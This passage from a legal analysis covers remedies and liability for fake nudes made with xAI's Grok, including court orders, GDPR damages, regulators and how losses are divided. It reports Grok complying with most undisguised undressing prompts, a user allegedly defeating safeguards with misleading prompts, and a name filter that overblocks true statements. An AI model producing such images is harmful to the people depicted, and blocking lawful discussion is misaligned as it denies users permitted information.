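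The companies argued that the user makes the picture and merely uses Grok as a tool. The judge replied in paragraph 4.21 that X.AI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, "irrespective of whether the defendants are independently liable" for them. This removes most of the doubt about whether the order depends on the companies' own liability. European courts often make orders that do not, for instance when they tell an internet provider to block a pirate site although the provider has done nothing wrong.

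A woman seeking damages from xAI therefore can't use the judgment as proof that the company owes them. xAI might even cite it against her, because the judge called the company an "internet intermediary", a term lawyers generally use for hosts and network providers. But the judge used the term to explain why xAI could prevent the pictures, and didn't consider whether their content came from xAI or from the user.

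The companies had four weeks to appeal. As of early December, nobody appears to have reported an appeal or any penalty payment, and it is unclear how well the companies have complied. Virginia's investigators said in November that Grok's results were still inconsistent, which is a reason to doubt compliance, though they weren't testing pictures of Dutch residents.

#### Orders in other countries

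In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't give people a right to a court order against future violations, but that member states are free to provide one. The Dutch route therefore isn't available in every member state. In England, Jess Asato sued in June and was still waiting in December for a decision on the order she requested. In the US, a ban on a tool must also comply with the First Amendment. Minnesota's law against nudification tools has been on hold since October (*US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

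### Removing the pictures

An affected person can usually get a picture removed fastest by reporting it to the site that hosts it, because she doesn't have to prove who made it.

Since 19 May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. She has to sign the request, show where the picture is, state that she didn't consent to its publication and give her contact details. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. The act doesn't give her the right to sue a website or app that ignores her request.

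The act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it wouldn't have helped Jane Doe with her bikini picture. It also defines a digital forgery as a picture that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real one, so xAI could still make its argument about obvious fakes. X is clearly a site for users' content, but a standalone image generator probably isn't.

The law puts other people's lawful speech at risk. It protects sites that remove a lawful picture in good faith and doesn't require them to let the person who posted it respond. A site that receives a dubious request about, say, a newsworthy photograph therefore has good reason to delete it before checking the request. This seems acceptable for realistic nudes, where a wrong removal usually does much less harm than a wrong refusal, but the law would be a bad model for handling false statements or caricatures.

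If the woman took the original photograph herself, she may also own the copyright. She can then send a copyright notice, which also works for bikini pictures.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to handle reports of illegal content promptly and explain their decisions, but it sets no fixed number of hours. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating whether X's complaints procedures meet the EU's rules. X went to court to halt the investigation, as The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X* (2026) reported in June. The British government announced its own 48-hour rule in February.

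#### Erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase data it has processed unlawfully. The controller must normally respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. Unlike a takedown, erasure also covers the uploaded photograph, the stored output and any copies the company has set aside for training. If the controller has made the picture public, it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants any copies they hold deleted too.

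An affected person who plans to sue should be careful about asking the company to delete their data right away, because they may need its logs in court, for instance to find out which user made the request to the AI system. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, they can ask the company to keep the data for their claim but otherwise stop using it.

Erasure doesn't stop a user who still has her photograph from uploading it and generating a new version of the picture within seconds, even if xAI has completely deleted the old one and retrained its model without her pictures. Some platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive pictures. This works well against reposts but misses newly generated pictures, because their fingerprints are new.

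To block only pictures of her, the provider would need a biometric template of her face and would have to check every photo that users upload against it, including photos of other people. A woman who has just lost control of her image may not want to give xAI that template. If the provider refused to undress anyone, it would need neither the template nor the scanning, and it would also protect people who don't yet know that they are targets. For undressing tools, a general safeguard is therefore more private and more effective than an individual right to be left out.

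#### Rectification

Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. It cannot help against a fake nude, which has no accurate version. It suits a chatbot's false accusation better, but providers tend to block such answers instead of correcting them. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. Such a filter blocks the false story, but also true statements about him and everyone else with the same name.

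### Compensation

The CJEU has worked out the rules on compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR in a series of cases since 2023:

- In *Österreichische Post* (2023), it held that the claimant must prove a violation, damage and a causal link between them. A violation alone isn't enough, but the damage need not reach any level of seriousness.
- In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), about a hacked tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can count as damage.
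- In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), it held that compensation must make good the damage and not punish the controller, so a reckless company pays no more than a careless one. The law presumes that the controller was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

These rules suit a claim over a fake nude fairly well. The woman depicted can describe her distress, and friends or colleagues can confirm it. She doesn't need the diagnosis that the EU's new product liability rules require. It is harder to prove that xAI is a controller and that it broke the GDPR.

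In *Patērētāju tiesību aizsardzības centrs* (2024), a Latvian consumer agency had published a video in which a character imitated a well-known motoring journalist without his consent. The CJEU held that an apology can be sufficient compensation if it fully makes good the damage. An apology might be enough for a mildly embarrassing imitation, but it is hard to see how one could fully compensate a schoolgirl whose classmates have shared a fake nude of her.

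#### What courts have awarded

No European court appears to have awarded damages against an AI provider for a sexual deepfake. Awards in other privacy cases give a rough idea of the possible amounts.

| Case | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Court of Justice (2024) | Strangers collected Facebook users' data and put them online | About €100 suggested for loss of control alone |
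| *Bindl v Commission* (2025) | The European Commission sent a website visitor's internet address to Meta in the US | €400 |
| *Kočner v Europol* (2024) | Intimate messages from a murder suspect's phone reached the press | €2,000 |
| *Russmedia*, first court in Cluj | A false advertisement presented a woman as offering sexual services | €7,000, which a second court reversed |
| *Reid v Price* (2020), England | A celebrity disclosed sexual material about her former husband | £25,000 |
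| *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), England | A man secretly filmed his partner naked and posted pictures on a pornographic site | About £97,000, including the cost of treatment |

*Russmedia* is the closest case to one involving a fake nude, because the advertisement was sexual, false and public. The larger English awards involved real intimate material, and the woman in *FGX* had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. An English court might award less for a picture that viewers know is fake. But it might award more if the defendant behaved especially badly, which the CJEU doesn't allow under the GDPR.

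Damages of a few thousand euros rarely justify an individual lawsuit against a large company, particularly in countries where the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Collective claims spread the cost, but a Dutch foundation that seeks damages has to meet the stricter requirements that Offlimits avoided. If several companies are liable, how they divide the damages among themselves is a separate question.

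Some American statutes set the amount of damages in advance, so claimants needn't prove the value of their distress. Illinois's biometric law provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. California's wiretap law provides $5,000 per violation, so a person whose phone call was secretly recorded could receive more than the victims of many European privacy violations.

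A 2022 federal law lets people claim $150,000 from anyone who shares intimate pictures of them without consent, but it is unclear whether the law covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would make clear that it does and would raise the sum to $250,000 in cases connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal. The House doesn't appear to have passed it by early December.

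The bill mainly targets users who knowingly make or share such pictures. A claimant would still have to identify the user, usually by asking a court to order the platform to disclose who was behind the account, and the user might be unable to pay. In 2023, a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had posted intimate pictures of her, but her lawyer admitted that she would probably never collect it.

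### Regulators and prosecutors

Anyone can complain to a data protection regulator free of charge, without a lawyer and without knowing how the company's systems work. The regulator can demand documents, order changes and impose a fine, but it can't award compensation. The CJEU held in *Land Hessen* (2024) that a regulator needn't fine a company for every violation it finds. Ofcom doesn't decide individual complaints, although it uses them as evidence.

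Six inquiries into X or xAI bear on the Grok affair. None appears to have produced a final decision by early December.

| Regulator | Opened | Subject | Position | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | April 2025 | XIUC's use of public posts to train Grok | No decision announced | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | February 2026 | Sexualised images of people in Europe | No decision announced | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
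| European Commission | January 2026 | X's assessment of the risks of adding Grok | Open | 6% of turnover |
| Coimisiún na Meán (Ireland) | November 2025 | X's complaints procedures | X was challenging it in court in June | 6% of turnover |
| Ofcom (UK) | January 2026 | X's duties over illegal content | No provisional finding by mid-October | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| ICO (UK) | February 2026 | Use of personal data by XIUC and X.AI | No outcome announced | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |

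The training inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced before the scandal, may matter less to the people in the pictures than its second inquiry. The first concerns what X's users posted, while the second examines whether XIUC could lawfully process those people's data to make and publish the images.

X's own risk reports may count against it in the European Commission's inquiry. According to Vergnolle, one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Both look bad for the companies, although the rating wasn't about Grok.

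Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the regulator set aside the child-protection part of its case, without deciding whether X had broken those rules, to concentrate on illegal content such as intimate images. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X, and the company had fixed this at once. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. Such an order would achieve more than a fine, but it would also cut off millions of lawful users of X.

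#### How long fines take

The Irish regulator's case against Google shows how slow this route can be. Some of the complaints about Google's use of location data dated back to 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). The regulator began its investigation in 2020 and fined Google €403 million in September 2026 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). At that pace, it would decide the case on Grok's pictures in 2032. The European Commission's first case against X under the Digital Services Act was faster, taking two years and ending in December 2025 with a fine of €120 million.

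Companies can delay paying fines for years. In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. By September 2026, the Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). None of that money went to the people whose data the companies had misused.

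A complaint can still be worthwhile. A regulator's findings may give later claimants evidence they could not have gathered themselves, and informal pressure can work much faster than a fine, as it did with Grok Bot.

#### Criminal cases

Criminal law mostly punishes users. The British offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image came into force on 6 February 2026, so prosecutors can't use it against people who made such requests in January. Sharing intimate images without consent, including fake ones, was already a crime. But if a user only typed a request and @grok posted the picture, the user's lawyer can argue that he didn't share it.

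Prosecutors can also investigate companies, and in France victims can join a criminal case and claim compensation in it. French prosecutors suspected in March that Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. Joining a case would help the people in the pictures only if the charges concerned the pictures, because the victims of an inflated company value are investors.

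### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Usual defendant | Speed | What she must show | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ban on the tool | Provider, and a network that offers it | Weeks in Dutch summary proceedings, often years elsewhere | That the tool still makes unlawful pictures. In Amsterdam, one video was enough | None if a foundation sues. Otherwise high, and Offlimits recovered only €2,227 of its costs |
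| Takedown request | The site that hosts the picture | 48 hours in the US, no fixed deadline in the EU | Where the picture is, and that she didn't consent | Free |
| Erasure | Controller | One to three months, longer if the company refuses | Who she is, and why the company must delete the data | Free unless she has to sue |
| Compensation under the GDPR | Controller, sometimes a processor | Usually years | A violation, damage and a causal link | Lawyers' fees, and often the other side's if she loses |
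| Fixed damages under American statutes | User for intimate pictures, companies for face scans and recordings | Usually years | That the defendant broke the statute, but not the value of her distress | Often nothing in advance if a lawyer works for a share |
| Complaint to a regulator | Provider or network | Months for informal pressure, years for a fine | Enough facts for the regulator to start | Free |
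| Report to the police | Mainly the user | Months to years | Enough for the police to investigate. Prosecutors must prove guilt | Free |

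## How the loss is divided among provider, distributor and user

When a woman wins damages over a fake nude, the user who requested it, the provider whose model made it and the platform that published it may all owe her money. A court then has to decide how much she can demand from each, and how they share the cost. European and American law differ most when one of the wrongdoers, usually the user in fake nude cases, can't pay or can't be found.

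Suppose an anonymous user, who is never found, has a chatbot undress a woman in a photo and post the result on a social network that belongs to an unrelated company. A court values her loss at €20,000, more than most European privacy awards so far. It holds the user 60 percent responsible, the chatbot's provider 25 percent and the social network 15 percent.

### Full compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR makes every controller involved in unlawful processing liable for the damage that processing causes. A processor is liable only if it breached duties that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or departed from the controller's lawful instructions, so a cloud company that only rents computers to the chatbot's provider would usually owe nothing.

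Under paragraph 3, a company escapes liability only if it proves that it bears no responsibility at all for what caused the damage, even if someone else behaved worse. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, criminals hacked the agency and put the data of millions of people online. *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that the agency might still have to pay unless it could prove that it was in no way responsible. A controller also can't excuse itself by blaming someone who acts under its authority, such as a careless employee, as the law firm William Fry notes in its summary of the *juris* case (2024).

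A chatbot's user doesn't work for the provider, so he is more like the hackers. The provider would have to show that it had appropriate safeguards and that the user got around them in a way it couldn't reasonably have prevented. xAI would find this hard to show for January 2026, when Grok complied with most of the undisguised prompts in Reuters' test.

If several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, paragraph 4 makes each of them liable for the entire damage. The woman can therefore demand €20,000 from the platform alone, although the court held it only 15 percent responsible. The platform might argue that it took part only in publishing the picture, not in making it. That could help if much of her distress came from knowing the user had the picture, but it wouldn't help much if her distress came mainly from other people seeing it.

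The judge can divide the damages in the same lawsuit only if the woman still receives full compensation, according to recital 146, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. With the user missing, the judge couldn't just order the provider to pay 25 percent and the platform 15 percent, because she would receive only 40 percent of her damages.

#### Unequal shares and recourse

Joint controllers don't necessarily bear equal shares. In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the case about the Facebook fan page, the CJEU said that they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court has to assess each one's responsibility in the circumstances. The GDPR has no formula for dividing responsibility. A judge might consider who chose the victim, who could have blocked the request and who ignored her complaints.

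Under paragraph 5, whoever paid the woman can claim back from the other controllers the part that corresponds to their responsibility (the right of recourse). If the provider paid her, it can recover €3,000 from the platform. In theory it can also recover €12,000 from the user, but he has disappeared, so the provider bears €17,000. If she had sued the platform instead, it could have recovered €5,000 from the provider and would have borne €15,000.

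It seems arbitrary for her choice of defendant to decide who bears the user's share, especially if she chose one company only because it has an office in her country. Section 426 of the German Civil Code may offer a better solution, since it makes the remaining debtors share the part that nobody can collect. If they shared it in proportion to their own responsibility, the provider would bear €12,500 and the platform €7,500. The CJEU doesn't appear to have decided whether courts may add such a national rule to Article 82.

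Recourse under paragraph 5 also depends on the user being a controller. If he falls under the household exemption, the provider has to rely on national law or its contract with him.

### Several liability in the United States

Most American states have the jury assign each wrongdoer a percentage of fault, a system called comparative fault. These states differ on whether a wrongdoer owes only that percentage of the loss or all of it.

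California's Supreme Court held in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978) that each defendant who caused an injury can be liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that a defendant's percentage of fault measures its blame relative to the others, and doesn't show that the defendant caused only that fraction of the injury. The woman's case is an example, because without the provider's model there would have been no picture and so no loss.

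California voters partly reversed this in 1986 with Proposition 51. Its supporters objected to the "deep pocket rule", under which a city could have to pay for an entire car accident because the drunk driver had no money. Each wrongdoer is still liable for all of a claimant's economic losses, such as wages and medical bills. But each is liable for only its own percentage of her non-economic losses, which include the main harms of a fake nude: emotional distress, humiliation and injury to reputation. Proposition 51 applies to personal injury cases based on comparative fault, so a court would first have to decide whether a claim over a fake nude is such a case.

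If it is, and her whole loss is distress, the provider owes her €5,000 and the platform €3,000. She loses the remaining €12,000. If €4,000 of the loss were lost wages and therapy costs, she could collect that in full, plus 40 percent of the other €16,000, for a total of €10,400.

#### Deliberate wrongdoers

In California, a careless company owes only its own share of the non-economic damages, even when somebody else did the harm on purpose. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot. The jury held the attacker 75 percent responsible and the bar 20 percent, and an appeal court held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the non-economic damages.

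A deliberate wrongdoer gets no such reduction. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a man died after sheriff's deputies restrained him. The jury held one deputy only 20 percent responsible, but also found that he had committed battery, an intentional tort. The California Supreme Court held him liable for all the non-economic damages.

The missing user would therefore owe the woman the full €20,000, but she couldn't collect it. Under the same rule, the provider could also owe the full amount if she proved that the company itself committed an intentional tort. Jane Doe's suit against xAI includes a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which is harder to prove than negligence but could be worth much more if the user can't pay.

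Other states protect the claimant better. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a nurse attacked by a psychiatric patient sued the psychiatrist for failing to prevent the attack. Tennessee's Supreme Court held that the patient's deliberate act did not reduce the psychiatrist's share, since the attack was the risk that the psychiatrist should have guarded against. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly makes a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under that approach, the provider would owe €17,000.

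This seems the better rule for undressing tools. Almost any company looks only slightly to blame compared with a man who sets out to humiliate someone. If the company owes only a small percentage of the loss, its duty to prevent such abuse has the least effect in the cases for which the duty exists.

New York limits some defendants in personal injury cases to their own share of non-economic damages, but its courts don't count the fault of an absent wrongdoer whom the claimant couldn't bring to court despite reasonable efforts. If the user were absent for this reason, the provider and the platform would divide the whole loss in the ratio of 25 to 15.

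Texas law is less generous to claimants. Even for lost wages, a defendant there normally owes more than its own share only if it is over 50 percent responsible. The defendant can also ask the jury to assign a share to an unknown criminal. Where to sue xAI is in dispute, and the law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X's choice of a Texas district far from its headquarters was a form of "judge shopping". If Texas law also governed the division of damages, that choice could cost claimants most of their compensation.

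The table compares the rules for the €20,000 loss, assuming that both companies can pay and neither acted intentionally.

| Rule | She collects | Provider bears | Platform bears | She goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the provider pays her | €20,000 | €17,000 | €3,000 | Nothing |
| GDPR, if the platform pays her | €20,000 | €5,000 | €15,000 | Nothing |
| GDPR, if the companies share the missing part | €20,000 | €12,500 | €7,500 | Nothing |
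| California, distress only | €8,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 | €12,000 |
| California, €4,000 of it financial loss | €10,400 | €6,500 | €3,900 | €9,600 |
| Texas | €8,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 | €12,000 |
| New York, if she searched properly for the user | €20,000 | €12,500 | €7,500 | Nothing |

### *xAI v. Harwood*

A company that expects to pay for its users' wrongs can try to recover the money from them by contract. On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026), the company alleges that he uploaded non-sexual pictures of adults and minors to Grok and tried to turn them into sexually explicit ones. It wants unspecified damages and a court order permanently banning him from Grok.

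xAI bases its case on its terms of service, which forbid undressing real people in pictures and sexualising children. The complaint also alleges that Harwood created several accounts and entered misleading prompts, as Maruf reports for CNN. xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

The terms also contain an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover the company's losses. The clause applies to all claims, damages and legal fees related to Harwood's use of Grok, including other people's privacy claims. If one of the people in the pictures sued xAI and won, the company would want Harwood to pay.

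In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Mike Masnick criticizes xAI's suit against Harwood, although he has long argued that users rather than platforms should answer for what users do. He objects that xAI's complaint omits the company's own role in building and promoting the tool. He found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so it is unclear what Harwood would have to reimburse. xAI's contract argument also isn't limited to crimes, so the company could use it against people who broke its terms in much less serious ways.

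Tech Brew compares the case with one that Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group that had allegedly stolen access keys and hacked its image generator. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. If he got past Grok's safeguards with misleading prompts, he would bear more of the blame, but xAI would still have to explain which safeguards it had and why wording alone was enough to defeat them.

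The lawsuit may therefore serve partly to show that xAI acts against abusers. The company says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and reported suspected child abuse material 73,604 times, which led to at least 244 arrests. Those figures suggest that it pursues some offenders, but they don't show how many it misses. No court appears to have ruled in the case by early December, and Harwood's criminal charges are separate.

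#### What an indemnity clause can and can't do

An indemnity clause doesn't bind the affected person, because she isn't a party to the contract. She can still sue xAI for everything the law allows, and the clause only affects whether xAI can recover the money from Harwood afterwards. xAI has reason to request indemnity only if it might owe his victims something, so winning this case wouldn't prove that it owes them nothing. Similarly, under Article 26 of the GDPR, a person can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers, however they divide their duties by contract.

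A person with a Grok account accepted the terms as a user, not as the victim of another user. Law360 reported that xAI has already used its terms against Ashley St. Clair, whom it accuses of suing in the wrong state. Making her reimburse the company for her own claim would be a much bigger step, and it is hard to imagine a court allowing it merely because the clause covers "any and all claims".

The clause may not fully protect xAI against Harwood. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Supreme Court of Texas held that one party has to cover the consequences of the other's negligence only if the contract specifically states this. The clause, as Techdirt quotes it, doesn't mention xAI's negligence. If Texas law applies and a victim wins because xAI was careless with its filters, Harwood may not have to cover xAI's loss. In the EU, a consumer could also argue that such a broad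 promise is an unfair term and doesn't bind him.

Indemnities work better between companies than between a company and its users. A model supplier can require the firm that runs an app to cover claims over the app's pictures and to buy insurance. If the operator of an undressing app has only a few thousand euros and no insurance, its indemnity is worth little more than one from a user who cannot be found.

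### Principles for dividing responsibility

Lawyers and economists have proposed several principles for deciding who should pay. These principles tend to lead to the same answer in simple cases, such as an undressing app whose owner runs the model and advertises what it does. Their answers differ more when a chain of companies is involved, as when someone makes a fake nude with a modified open-weight model.

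One way to divide the loss is by how much control each party had over the harmful output. Hacker and Holweg treat the output of a customised model as the joint result of the original developer's work and the later changes. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing it. If the original doesn't produce the harmful content under standard conditions, the fault probably lies with whoever customised it. This test would work well for an add-on that reproduces one woman's face. It works less well for Grok, where the user chooses the victim and xAI controls whether the request succeeds. Dividing the loss by control also favours developers that publish dangerous models, because they have no control over a model after choosing to publish it.

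Profit is a reason for a company to bear some of the loss, because it seems fair that someone who earns money from a risky activity should also pay for the harm. This principle applies to app stores, which take a share of what nudification apps earn. But profit is a poor measure of how much each party should pay. If it were the test, a hobbyist who makes a free add-on for generating images of a former girlfriend would owe nothing, though he is more to blame than the store. It would also be odd if xAI owed less because Grok lost money.

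**Foreseeability.** Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold a model's developer liable for risks that come only from how someone else uses the model, unless the developer failed, for instance, to warn of known limitations. Foreseeability helps decide whether a company should be liable at all, since nobody can guard against a risk they couldn't have known about. It is less useful for dividing the loss, because everyone in the chain could foresee that people would use an unfiltered image editor to undress others in photos, and the user also knew who the victim would be.

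The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A more useful test here is who can prevent the harm cheaply and will respond to the threat of paying for it. For undressing tools, that is usually the provider. The user could prevent the harm most cheaply, by leaving the victim alone, but the threat of damages hardly affects someone who expects to stay anonymous.

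The provider's share of the loss affects whether it pays for safeguards. Suppose a filter would cost €8 million a year and prevent 1,000 fake nudes, each causing a loss of €20,000. The filter is worth buying, because it prevents €20 million of harm. But a provider that owes only 25 percent of each loss would save €5 million in damages and lose money on the filter, while one that owes the whole loss would save €20 million and come out ahead. If only one victim in ten sues, the filter saves even a fully liable provider just €2 million. Private claims alone then won't produce enough safeguards, which is a good reason to have fines as well.

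Once a court has found that a company contributed to the harm, the company's ability to pay becomes relevant to who should bear the missing user's €12,000 share. The company can insure against such losses or spread them over millions of subscribers, while the woman can do neither and did nothing wrong. But wealth doesn't make a company more at fault, and a careful provider shouldn't pay merely because it has money.

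These principles support separating the victim's claim from the final division of the loss. Foreseeability and control are good tests of which companies should be liable to the victim. Those companies should compensate her in full, because they are better able than she is to bear the risk that the user cannot be found. They can then divide the cost among themselves according to how much each could have done to prevent the harm.

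### Strict liability modelled on pharmaceutical law

Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, proposes a new kind of strict liability for false statements by AI systems, modelled on section 84 of Germany's Pharmaceuticals Act. Under that section, a drug manufacturer is liable, even if it was careful, when people use a medicine as intended and it does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. The state lets useful but risky medicines onto the market, and in return the manufacturer pays for harm beyond that limit.

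Under the proposal, an AI developer or deployer would be liable without fault if its system made false statements at more than a scientifically acceptable rate and caused serious harm. Legislators could set acceptable rates for particular uses. As a last resort, a court could order the model deleted. The GDPR's rules on correction, erasure and compensation would need changing to fit.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is the obvious candidate for compensation, because he used ChatGPT as intended and it falsely described him as a child murderer. But the focus on error rates could leave him uncompensated. If a chatbot makes such an accusation once in ten million answers, a regulator might well find that rate acceptable, although the accusation is just as bad for him. A fairer approach would let the regulator use the error rate to decide whether the product may stay on the market, and compensate the person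 whatever the rate.

The proposal fits fake nudes poorly. A user who makes a fake nude of a classmate isn't using a general image editor as its provider intends, at least if the provider forbids this and enforces the rule. The German act also covers only death and significant injury to health, so a version for privacy would need a wider definition of harm. The act's insurance requirement would be worth copying, though. Drug manufacturers must have insurance or similar cover for the claims they might face, up to a maximum set in the act. The same duty for companies that offer image generators would help victims of small providers more than another rule about what percentage of the loss each party bears.

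Hacker relies on more ordinary duties for other violations of personality rights. Developers and deployers should each do what they reasonably can to prevent them, and a deployer could avoid liability with built-in filters, regular reviews and an effective way of handling complaints. If both fail in their duties, Hacker would make them jointly and severally liable. This approach suits cases involving fake nudes better than the pharmaceutical model does, and it lets a careful company avoid liability.

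### Objections to full liability

Critics worry most that companies will block too much. A provider that owes €20,000 for a picture, instead of only its own €5,000 share, stands to lose four times as much by accepting a doubtful request. It earns almost nothing from any single picture, so it may refuse thousands of lawful requests to avoid producing one unlawful picture.

The harm done by refusals depends on the tool. Lawful users lose little if an image editor refuses to undress people in photos, but journalists, historians and voters lose much more if a chatbot refuses to discuss named people. Legislators could therefore apply full liability to sexual images and be more cautious about false statements. Article 82(3) also gives providers some protection, since a provider that proves it was in no way responsible owes nothing.

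Full liability could also ruin small developers. A start-up that a court holds 5 percent responsible might have to pay the entire loss if the other companies are insolvent or abroad. To prevent this, some states make only defendants above a certain share, such as 50 percent, liable for everything. But a threshold of 50 percent would leave the woman in the example with €8,000, because neither company reaches it. It would also give companies a reason to split one service among several firms so that none has a large share.

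Hacker and Holweg suggest simplifying the paperwork for small firms while keeping them liable. That is sensible, because a fake nude does the same harm whoever made the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives small firms some relief by letting a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree by contract not to seek recourse from that company. The injured person keeps her full claim, and the larger firm bears the cost.

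Holding the company fully liable doesn't release the user, who Masnick thinks should be the one to pay. His view is appealing because the user meant to do harm, and users may feel that their conduct has no consequences if a company always compensates the victim. But full liability gives the company a reason to pursue the user, and the company has his account details, its own logs and lawyers, while the woman may have only a screenshot.

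In practice this reason may be weak. A company won't spend €50,000 on lawyers to recover €12,000 from a student, and most users will fear the police more than a claim for recourse. To make recourse easier, a company could also demand identity documents from every user and record everything they type. That would help it find the few who make fake nude images of strangers, but it would reduce everyone else's privacy. Legislators who make companies pay for users who can't be found should therefore limit what data those companies may collect to find them.
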